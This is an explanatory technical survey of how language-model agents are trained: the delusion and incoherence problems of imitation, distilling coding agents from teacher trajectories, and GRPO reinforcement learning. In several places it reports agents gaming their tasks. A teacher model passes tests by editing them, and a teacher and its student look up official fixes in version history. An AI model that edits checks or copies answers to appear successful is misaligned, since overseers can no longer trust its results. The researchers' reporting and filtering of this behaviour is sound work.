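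Ortega and colleagues showed how this can ruin exploration in a simulated bandit task with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The researchers built an exact probability model of this expert and used it to choose 20 actions, without specifying which arm was best. When the model treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they report. In one of those runs, it chose the same bad arm 19 times out of 20. When it treated those choices as its own interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

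A model can keep picking a bad arm despite repeated losses. The expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is the best one, so each pick multiplies the model's odds that the arm is best by six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, since the best arm loses 25% of the time and the others 75%. Picking an arm and losing therefore doubles the odds, when they should have fallen by two thirds.

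More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the model's predictions about the expert are already exact. The problem therefore differs from compounding error, which would disappear if the learner could predict the expert perfectly. The delusion matters less when the observations reveal whatever the expert knew. An agent that reads the date parser's code, for example, has little need to infer the fault from its own earlier guess.

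Feedback from real outcomes also helps. If the stock-trading model retrains on records of its own trades, where about half the purchases are followed by losses, it learns to predict a profit with probability 1/2. This corrects the delusion but doesn't teach the model when to buy.

Douglas and colleagues found much the same in an experiment with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten are the same in every game, but those of the last five change from game to game. A small transformer trained on demonstrations by experts who knew the whole code could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the rest. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures. This mostly corrected the model's confidence. A measure of the gap between its predicted chance that the lock was open and the true chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the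 share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained for the same total number of steps on random play, without demonstrations, opened only 0.05%, so nearly all the skill came from the demonstrations.

### The three-card game

A model can also act badly when nothing in the world is hidden from it. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player lays three cards, one at a time, choosing a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart always loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

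Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose every card at random. All eight sequences are equally common, so a player lays three diamonds, and wins, in 1/8 of games. A player opens with a heart in 1/2 of games and wins half of those, which makes another 1/4. Players therefore win 3/8 of all games, and the share of winning games that open with a diamond is

$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{\frac18}{\frac18+\frac14}=\frac13$$

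A developer can turn this predictor into an agent by conditioning it on winning, that is, by asking which card comes next in a game that the player goes on to win. The agent then opens with a heart two times out of three. This correctly predicts how the random players opened the games they won, but it is a poor way to play. After opening with a diamond, the agent would always play two more, because no other continuation wins. However, its prediction of the first card depends on how often the random players won after opening with a diamond, and they lost three times out of four.

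Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The agent chooses its first card as though a less competent player were about to take over. It will tend to avoid any plan that succeeds only after several good moves in a row, such as a large program rewrite that most programmers would abandon halfway.

Retraining the agent on its own winning games gradually removes the problem. In its first round of play, the agent opens with a diamond in 1/3 of games and wins all of them. It opens with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of them, so the two openings produce equally many wins. After retraining on those wins, it opens with a diamond half the time. The next two rounds raise this to 2/3 and then 4/5. The odds of a diamond double each round because the agent wins twice as often after a diamond as after a heart.

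| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues state only the figures of 1/3 and 2/3 for the predictor's opening card, and the other figures follow from the rules by arithmetic. They also show that conditioning on a win helps a great deal before any retraining, because it makes the agent play perfectly after a diamond, even though the agent opens with a diamond too rarely.

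The incoherence gets much worse in a longer game. If the game has ten cards instead of three, and only ten diamonds guarantee a win, a random player who opens with a diamond wins one game in 512. The conditioned predictor would open with a diamond in about one game in 257, and it would need eight rounds of retraining to do so half the time.

### The proof and the noughts-and-crosses experiment

Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by the chance of winning after it. In a game with one move, the probability of action *a* after *k* rounds is therefore

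$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{win}\mid a)^k$$

and the actions with the best chance of winning eventually crowd out the rest. For longer games, the proof works backwards. The last moves become optimal first, and earlier moves then succeed or fail according to how well the improved agent plays from there.

The proof assumes a finite game in which the player either wins or loses at the end. It also assumes that the original predictor gives every action some probability in every situation, because an action the agent never tries can't appear in a winning game. Finally, it assumes that each round of retraining is exact, as if the developer had unlimited games to learn from. In the ten-card game, a developer would need to collect hundreds of wins before expecting to see one that opened with a diamond.

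Their experiment used noughts and crosses and a Decision Transformer, a transformer that learns from trajectories labelled with their rewards, so that a user can ask it for the actions of a high-scoring trajectory. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice on its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first retraining and stayed at 0.68 after the second.

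Retraining clearly improved its play, but the experiment gives little support to the explanation. When the model moved first, its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that incoherence falls in the limit, but the better scores could have come from something else, such as more practice at the positions that come up against a random opponent. The final scores are also modest, since a perfect player would beat a random one nearly every time.

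Douglas and colleagues suggest that a developer might want to keep these flaws, because a powerful predictor that systematically mispredicts its own influence, or its ability to carry out a long plan, might be easier to oversee than one trained through practice. They haven't tested this.

### Feedback without a particular algorithm

These arguments show that a model can need feedback on its own actions, but they don't show that it needs RL. In DAgger, an expert corrects the learner and nobody scores its attempts. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar method for correcting delusions. The model acts, and the expert then reveals what he would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action while keeping the model's own action in the history. In the padlock experiment, the model just learned to predict the results of its own attempts.

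The three-card game comes closest to requiring RL. Retraining on wins counts as RL in the broad sense, but the training step is ordinary SFT on a filtered set of games. Developers use versions of this method. The proof gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate algorithm, except that a better one might need fewer games.

Not every imitator needs such feedback. Olmedo's mini-coder did well by copying another model's trajectories, and the theory suggests why this might work. A coding trajectory records nearly everything in the teacher's input, including the files and error messages, so little hidden information remains to cause delusions in the student. Imitating a single competent teacher also leaves less room for incoherence than imitating many players, most of them bad. If the teacher sometimes makes mistakes and fixes them, the trajectories also give the student examples of recovery.

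Better conditioning can help in the same way. If one player in ten in the three-card game were perfect, conditioning on a win would raise the chance of opening with a diamond only from 33% to about 49%. But if the records labeled the perfect players, a developer could prompt for one of them, and the predictor would open with a diamond every time. This works only when the training data contain experts and the prompt can specify them, so it's little help to a developer who wants an agent better than any in the data.

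### Whether a model could recognise its own actions

Ortega and colleagues' argument depends on the model treating its own text like everyone else's, which a capable model might not do. Agent scaffolds normally mark which text came from the model, and a good predictor could use those marks. If a man in a story knew nothing about shares and bought some after tossing a coin, a good predictor wouldn't predict that he profits every time. It could apply the same reasoning to a purchase marked as the output of a language model with no private information. The delusion would then disappear without any training on the model's own actions.

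But the model has to learn what those marks imply. Ortega and colleagues argue that an action by the model and the same action by an expert should count as two different symbols, and that a model has to learn the meaning of each separately. Text written before language models existed has no examples of what happens when a language model buys shares, so the model would have to generalise from examples of people who toss coins or guess in other ways.

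Newer text does have such examples. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that an assumption in its analysis breaks down when models train on AI-generated text, and Visokay and colleagues' estimates suggest that recent web data contain a lot of it. If that text includes agents' actions and their real results, such as a confident edit followed by a failed test, a model can learn from this second-hand feedback how agents like itself tend to fare. If the text includes the confident claims without the results, training on it could make things worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that relearns from its own output will only confirm its delusions.

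Incoherence is harder to escape this way, because the model has to predict how well it will play later as well as identify who is playing. It could predict its later play by reasoning in writing. Given the rules of the three-card game, a model can work out that it would follow one diamond with two more, and so open with a diamond. But in software, nobody can write down all the rules, and whether the model should start a large rewrite depends partly on how reliable it will be over the next fifty steps. The best evidence of its reliability is a record of its own attempts.

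The closest evidence from real language models comes from Schmied and colleagues' work on bandits, where the largest model was far less prone than the smallest to copy the most frequent choice in a made-up history. Larger models may therefore be less inclined to treat a past action as a reason to repeat it. But because the models hadn't produced those histories, the result doesn't show that the larger model recognised its own actions. Douglas and colleagues used a noughts-and-crosses model with only 2.68 million parameters, and they say full-scale language models should be tested next.

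## Agents made by copying demonstrations

Coding suits imitation well because a trajectory records nearly all the input the teacher model received. Since Olmedo trained mini-coder by imitation in 2025, several groups have taken the method much further. Their agents have about 32 billion parameters and now fix roughly half the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. These agents had no RL stage of their own, but they learned from stronger models that had been trained with RL.

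### From attempts to training data

Developers collect tasks, have a teacher model attempt them inside a scaffold, discard the bad attempts and fine-tune a student on the rest. *CaPtain* (2026), a paper on robot agents that act by writing code, uses a training loss that can be written as

$$-\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here *a_t* is everything the agent wrote in turn *t*, including its reasoning. The history *h_t* contains the task and all earlier turns, including the environment's replies. Developers mask those replies, which means they appear only as context and the student isn't trained to produce them. For the date filter, the student learns to produce the command that opens the file, but not the file's text.

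The weight *w_t* is normally 1, and setting it to 0 masks one of the agent's own turns. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masked turns in which a coding agent's command caused an avoidable error, such as a request for line 381 of a 380-line file. It still trained on the turns that corrected these errors, so the student learned the corrections without learning the mistakes. Without this masking, the larger student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 52.6% to 50.4%.

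Most of the work comes before training. Tao and colleagues assembled 32,000 tasks, about 18,000 from real changes to open-source projects and the rest made by inserting bugs into working code. The teacher model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, had up to 100 turns per task and produced a valid trajectory for about 30% of a sample of tasks. They kept some 14,000 trajectories that passed all the tests, after removing low-quality ones, such as those where the teacher passed by editing the tests. They also kept 4,000 failures in which the teacher found the right file but didn't fix the bug. Adding these raised the smaller student model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%.

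This method dates from 2023. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), three early projects, AgentTuning, FireAct and Agent-FLAN, each collected trajectories from a strong prompted model and fine-tuned smaller models on them.

Developers have since learned a lot about which tasks to use. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of tasks. For each source, they had the same teacher model write 10,000 trajectories and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on them. A source labelled AgentTuning-OS came last, and the student trained on it solved none of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The student trained on the best source solved 32%.

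### Coding agents without an RL stage

*SWE-smith* (2025) built 50,000 tasks from 128 code repositories, mostly by breaking working code until some tests failed. It then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 trajectories from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper didn't try RL, partly because of the cost.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, found a way to do without the tests. They pointed a teacher at a randomly chosen function in working code and told it, for example, that there was a bug nearby. The teacher changed something and wrote a description of the change. It then started afresh with only the description and tried to make the same change again. If *P*₁ is the set of lines changed in the first attempt and *P*₂ the set changed in the second, the check is the share of the first change that the second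 one recovered:

$$r=\frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Surprisingly, students did about equally well whether they learned from trajectories with *r* = 1, trajectories with *r* = 0 or unchecked first attempts. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong fix demonstrates useful skills, such as navigating a codebase and turning an intention into an edit. Their tests used at most 7,400 trajectories, and a difference between the thresholds narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.066), so checking may still help a little. But if the result holds, students gain mainly from seeing competent work rather than from filtering for success.

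The main results on SWE-bench Verified are:

| Work | Student | Trajectories | Teacher | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-smith* | Qwen2.5-32B | about 5,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 18,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 52.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 25,000 | GLM-4.6 | 54.2% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | GLM-4.7 | 54.0% |

Before this training, Qwen3-32B solved between 23% and 29%, depending on the scaffold and the length of the context window. Because these settings affect the scores, small differences between the rows are meaningless. Shen and colleagues' agent, for instance, solved 49.5% with a context window half as long. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a higher score, 64.0%, for a different Qwen3 model, which solved 22.0% before it was fine-tuned on trajectories for real software tasks.

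Two agents that other groups trained with RL from the same Qwen3-32B model solved 39.4% and 42.2%. Imitation is therefore competitive at this size, though the RL agents had far fewer tasks to learn from and no stronger model to copy. Imitation was not competitive with the best systems, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 74.2% in Tao and colleagues' comparison.

Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches the performance of one of those RL agents at 1/26 of the cost, and that about $2,000 of data generation and training is enough to beat earlier fully open-source agents. The $2,000 includes the cost of running the teacher, but not what Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, spent on training it.

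### Seventy-eight demonstrations

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs very few demonstrations if they are good enough. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 tasks in software development and research, and repeated each task until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,000 tokens and included the students' feedback and clarifications. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Z.ai's GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these 78 examples.

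Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on one dataset raised its average score on AgencyBench, a test of long multi-part tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000 coding trajectories from another dataset raised the score to only 47.8%.

AgencyBench has just ten tasks, however, and they closely resemble the training data. Xiao and colleagues' example of a query is a request to build a web-based Gomoku game with a replay function and increasingly strong computer opponents. One of the ten benchmark tasks is to build the same kind of game, also with a replay function, and with an advanced computer opponent. The average of seven scores from benchmarks less similar to the training data rose only from 42.1 to 45.6.

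GLM-4.5 was also already a capable agent. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that GLM-4.5's developers had included synthetic agent trajectories in its training before fine-tuning. The 78 examples probably taught it how to organise a particular kind of project, using skills it already had. The result is therefore poor evidence that so few examples would turn a base model into an agent.

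### Agent data before fine-tuning

Developers increasingly add agent trajectories between general pretraining and SFT, in a stage called continued pretraining or mid-training. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the dataset is much larger and rougher than a fine-tuning set.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) trained a model on 500,000 successful software trajectories (30 billion tokens) from five scaffolds, with no tokens masked, so the model also learned to predict the environment's responses. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mixture with 39.4 billion tokens of agent trajectories. Filtering an early sample of about 860,000 trajectories removed only 1%, mostly unfinished runs and repetitive loops. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, discarded most of their teacher's attempts.

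*daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses whole trajectories to show a model how the result of one action leads to the next. Earlier training data for code models split the work into separate exercises, such as locating a fault or making an edit, which a model could practise without seeing that connection.

Su and colleagues measured how much such a stage adds. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a true base model, on about 300 billion tokens, many of them from synthetic records of web research. To make these records cheaply, they had a language model invent hard questions from facts on the web, then write a plan and a first search for each question without running the search.

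Su and colleagues also reused old trajectories. At each step, a model wrote several alternatives to what the agent had done. The new text included all the options, the agent's choice and the real result. It ended with whether the whole attempt had succeeded, so even failures were usable. The benefit of this second kind of data is doubtful. When they added it to the first kind, keeping the total at 50 billion tokens, one benchmark score rose by 3.1 points, another fell by 2.9 and a third didn't change.

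The extra stage as a whole helped more clearly. Su and colleagues fine-tuned both the original base model and their further-trained version on three different SFT sets, then tested them on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web:

| SFT set | Original base model | With continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| B | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| C | 24.5% | 38.8% |

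The best of these beat every open-source system in the comparison, though OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5%. The extra training didn't replace supervised fine-tuning, since the result still varied by 8.5 points depending on the fine-tuning dataset.

The gains also slow as the amount of training data grows. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that a small model's agent score kept rising throughout 340 billion tokens of such training, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much data. The total improvement was a little over 6%.

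### Where the teachers came from

None of these results comes from an agent with no RL in its history. OpenAI, Alibaba and Z.ai have all described RL as part of the training of the teacher models GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5. GLM-4.5's successors, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, very probably had RL too, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students also had earlier RL training. Qwen3-32B is a finished chat model, and Alibaba used RL on it before anyone fine-tuned it on trajectories.

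Su and colleagues' agent started from a base model and had no RL stage, which makes it look like an exception, but its training data included discarded trajectories from earlier agents. They say developers can keep collecting search results from attempts made during RL.

These agents therefore show that once good trajectories exist, a model can learn to act well from prediction alone, without RL in the last step. They don't show whether anyone could have produced such trajectories without RL.

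Imitation can also pass on unwanted habits. In Tao and colleagues' work, the teacher sometimes searched a project's version history for the official fix instead of working it out. The researchers hid the later history while collecting trajectories, so that the student would have no examples of this to copy. Yet the student solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified when the test environments might contain the fixes and 52.6% when they didn't, so it apparently still looked them up when it could. Nobody has shown where it learned to do this. The habit might have come from Qwen3-32B's earlier training, or the student might have treated the version history as another place to look.

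Demonstrations by people would avoid RL-trained teachers, but few exist. The WebShop agent that learned from about a thousand human trajectories did worse than PaLM given a single worked example. In Xiao and colleagues' project, doctoral students guided the work and GPT-5 carried it out. For coding agents, people mostly supply the tasks. Raoof and colleagues took many of their tasks from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had GLM-4.7 write the trajectories.

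Software developers leave a huge public record of their work, but it consists mainly of finished changes and rarely shows which files they read first or what they tried before the fix worked. Recording these steps by hand would take a long time. The attempts in Tao and colleagues' sample averaged about 60 turns, so a human version of their dataset would need roughly a million recorded actions.

An algorithm such as UCB can also be a teacher with no RL in its history, but programming has no equivalent.

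### Mistakes and lost skills

An agent trained to copy good demonstrations may have no example to follow once it goes off course. Shen and colleagues describe this problem in an agent that had learned to use the tools of one scaffold, SWE-agent. To connect it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, they had to translate every tool call and match details as small as the spacing in directory listings. Where the formats differed, the agent could get stuck rechecking an edit that it had already made correctly.

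Tao and colleagues masked only the mistakes, which preserves a trajectory's examples of recovery. *CaPtain* also masked some recovery loops, which avoids teaching bad habits but removes some of those examples. Longer trajectories may offer more of them. Raoof and colleagues got better students by dropping trajectories of fewer than five turns, even when they held the total amount of text constant, but they didn't check whether the longer trajectories contained more recoveries. To get examples of recovery from the student's own mistakes, developers have to let the student act, as in DAgger.

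Imitation seems to teach procedure faster than judgement. Tao and colleagues classified their student model's failures throughout training. Early on, 39% of the failures came from not reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. That problem disappeared after one pass through the data, and the student then often ran out of turns. By the end, most failures came from editing the wrong place or writing a fix that didn't work.

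Fine-tuning on one kind of task can also damage other skills. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 7,610 web-browsing trajectories as a comparison for their own data. The model's score fell from 36.8% to 13.2% on simulated customer service for a shop, and from 25.3% to 2.8% on the component problems of a scientific programming benchmark.

Greater variety seems to prevent much of this. Raoof and colleagues mixed data from four sources: two sets of software bugs, questions about ordinary computer use and questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos. Their 32-billion-parameter student improved on all seven benchmarks they tested, including medical and financial tasks they hadn't used to choose the data.

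More data helps too, but only if it adds something new. When Raoof and colleagues collected more attempts at the same tasks, their student model stopped improving at about 30,000 trajectories. Rewriting the tasks let it keep improving up to 100,000, even though one source contributed 21,000 versions of 997 questions. Adding lower-ranked sources didn't help, and a mixture of 16 sources did worse than a mixture of four. Similarly, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that an agent trained on SWE-smith's large set of mostly artificial bugs did slightly worse than one trained on a much smaller set of real bugs.

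### The limit set by the teacher

Better data can bring a student closer to its teacher's performance but rarely takes it much beyond that. Shen and colleagues' agent solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, while its teacher, GLM-4.6, solved 60.8% with the same context length. A student of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air came closer, solving 46.6% compared with its teacher's 50.5%.

Specialisation is a partial exception. Shen and colleagues trained a student on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a widely used web framework, and it solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 51.2% for its teacher. The difference is well within the noise, but it makes sense that a small model could match a larger one on a codebase that the small model was trained on and that was new to the larger one.

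A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored highest on the benchmarks, produced the worst student. One likely reason is that companies often hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, so developers may have only the models' actions to copy. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their teacher's trajectories and left only the tool calls, their student's score fell from 41% to 23%, about the same as with no training on trajectories.

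Extra computation can also raise the score of an agent trained on demonstrations. Tao and colleagues had their agent attempt each task 16 times and trained a second model to pick the most promising attempt, which raised the score from 52.6% to 58.8%. But the second model learned from thousands of attempts labelled as successes or failures, so this method adds a way to evaluate attempts, as RL does, although it doesn't change the agent's parameters.

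Developers at the frontier have no stronger agent to copy. Shen and colleagues, who chose imitation because RL was too difficult for a team of five, concede that RL may be the only way to progress further there. But RL for software agents typically still relies on a strong start from supervised training, because a model that almost never succeeds gives RL very little to reward (*Quality, Not Just Outcome*, 2026).

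## How reinforcement learning trains an agent

When no stronger agent exists to copy, a developer can have the model learn from its own attempts, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. But if every attempt fails, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a model to fix bugs, and one of the tasks is the faulty date filter. The scaffold copies the project into a sandbox, an environment where the agent's commands can't damage anything outside. The agent works there until it reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. The scaffold repeats this eight times, with a fresh copy of the project each time. The attempts differ because the program samples every token from the model's probabilities, so one attempt might begin by running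 the tests and another by opening the wrong file.

A verifier then tests each repaired project and gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass.

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many agent developers also use. It gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better that attempt did than the rest of its group:

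$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely.

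GRPO gives more weight to each attempt with the rarer outcome. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. GRPO also uses the failures, whereas the agent in the three-card game retrained only on its wins.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves memory by doing without this copy, but developers often run it with far more attempts per prompt because it compares each attempt only with the others in its group.

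### The update and its limits

GRPO changes the model's parameters θ to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$S_i=\sum_{n=1}^{N_i}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,n}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,n},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)}{N_i}$$

$$\rho_{i,n}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,n}\mid c_{i,n})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,n}\mid c_{i,n})}$$

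𝔼 is the average over tasks and the groups of attempts at them. *S_i* is the contribution of attempt *i*, averaged over its tokens. *N_i* is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt *i*, *y_{i,n}* is the *n*th of them, and *c_{i,n}* is everything that came before it, including the environment's replies. π_old is the version of the model that made the attempts, and π_θ is the version being trained. The ratio ρ_{i,n} is the token's probability under π_θ divided by its probability under π_old. The clip function leaves this ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.

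Suppose the model had a 30% chance of writing a certain token, and the attempt containing it succeeded. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in that chance once it reaches 36%. If the attempt had failed, the objective would stop rewarding decreases at 24%. This clipping limits how far the model can move based on eight attempts, which are weak evidence of whether an action was good or bad.

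The ratio differs from 1 because developers usually update the model several times on the same attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* describes gathering 8,192 answers at a time and splitting them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers. For the finished R1, the researchers set ε to 10, which allowed the ratio to rise to 11 and put no limit on how far it could fall. They report that a lower ε can prevent many tokens from affecting the update, while a higher one can make training unstable.

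The final term limits drift from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model that training started from. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek's researchers set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't keep the final model close to the original.

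### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the drift penalty still has an effect. The same problem occurs when every attempt succeeds, though by then the model has less left to learn.

If the model solves a task with probability *p*, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸:

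| Chance of solving the task | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% |

At a 1% success rate, the developer has to run about 13 groups, or 104 full attempts, to get one mixed group that the model can learn from. These figures apply to each task separately, so a benchmark average can mislead. A model that scores 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others would produce no mixed groups.

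*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The book recommends using an easier task, increasing the difficulty gradually, and checking before training that some groups of attempts have mixed results.

Several technical remedies help only if the model succeeds occasionally. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. This avoids diluting the update, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it also biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty, and instead gives harder tasks more attempts. At a 1% success rate, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 would lower the chance of having no successes from 92% to 53%, but more attempts don't help if the success rate is zero.

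Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested more elaborate remedies on an artificial puzzle in which a model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. A small Qwen model never found the path in a network with ten arms of ten points each, and training it with a variant of GRPO did not help. Nor did three methods meant to cope with rare rewards by scoring individual steps or encouraging varied answers. All four methods worked on a network with three arms of three points each, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

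Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles did work. When these included puzzles with five arms and five points per arm, the model solved about 85% of the ten-arm puzzles after ordinary RL. But the easier puzzles had to require the same skill as the harder ones. When they had only two arms, the model often explored just two branches before answering. When their arms had only two points, it learned to look up the answer and showed no sign of backtracking on harder puzzles. For real software, it's much less obvious which easy bugs a model could practice on to learn the skills that hard ones require.

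### Starting from demonstrations

A developer can also raise the initial success rate with a warm-up stage of SFT. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports that warm-up on real trajectories of tool use, recorded from start to finish, provides a much better starting point for RL than warm-up on synthetic ones stitched together from pieces.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, compared direct RL with RL after a warm-up. They trained two small Alibaba models on the same 3,200 software tasks, using GRPO. For the warm-up, a model with 122 billion parameters attempted each task once, and the small models learned from its successes. The scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

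| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 53.2% |
| RL only | 15.9% | 58.4% |
| SFT only | 21.5% | 57.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 24.4% | 59.9% |

Qwen3-8B had already had some SFT to teach it the scaffold's format. The further warm-up improved its final score by 8.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the stronger model. One would expect this difference if the weaker model's RL had suffered more from groups in which every attempt failed. But RL added only 2.9 points after the warm-up, compared with 4.7 without it. Most of the advantage came directly from copying the larger model.

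Hou and colleagues' method, SPLICE, uses the larger model only when every attempt in a group fails. The larger model picks a point in one of the failed attempts and writes three alternative continuations, each at most about 30% as long as an average attempt. The small model then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each alternative. Training makes an alternative more likely if it led to at least one success, and gives more weight to those that led to success more often.

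This raised the scores to 25.7% and 61.2%. The 8B model learned to solve 18.9% of a fixed set of tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% under GRPO. SPLICE still needs a more capable model, so it doesn't solve the problem for a developer at the frontier.

### What many turns add

In GRPO, every token in an attempt has the same advantage. Suppose the agent spends ten turns reading irrelevant files before it finds the date filter and fixes it. The update makes those ten turns more likely, along with the useful ones. If another attempt finds the right file but makes a bad edit, the update makes finding the right file less likely. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, because useful actions occur more often in successful attempts. But the signal for any one action is weak, and it weakens further as attempts get longer. On Hou and colleagues' software tasks, the 9B model's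 attempts averaged 83.7 turns.

Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that giving every turn the same advantage discards all the evidence from the middle of an attempt. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several methods that try to recover some of that evidence. One of them, GiGPO, finds environment states that several attempts reached and compares how well the attempts did from there. If two attempts reach the same failing test and only the one that opens the date parser next succeeds, opening the parser gets the credit.

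These methods still depend on some attempts succeeding. GiGPO calculates a step's value by discounting the final reward, so if every attempt fails, every step has a value of zero, as *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed attempts partial reward based on how similar their code is to code from successful ones. This distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts, but could also penalise a good solution that looks unusual.

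The environment can also reward partial progress. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on simple text games with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 0.29 before training. Training with PPO raised the score to 0.41 when the only reward came at the end, after about ten steps, and to 0.58 when nearly every step earned a reward. A reward about every three steps brought no improvement at all. With another algorithm, both of the more frequent schedules reached 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the final reward alone. More frequent rewards can help, but the result depends on the schedule and the algorithm.

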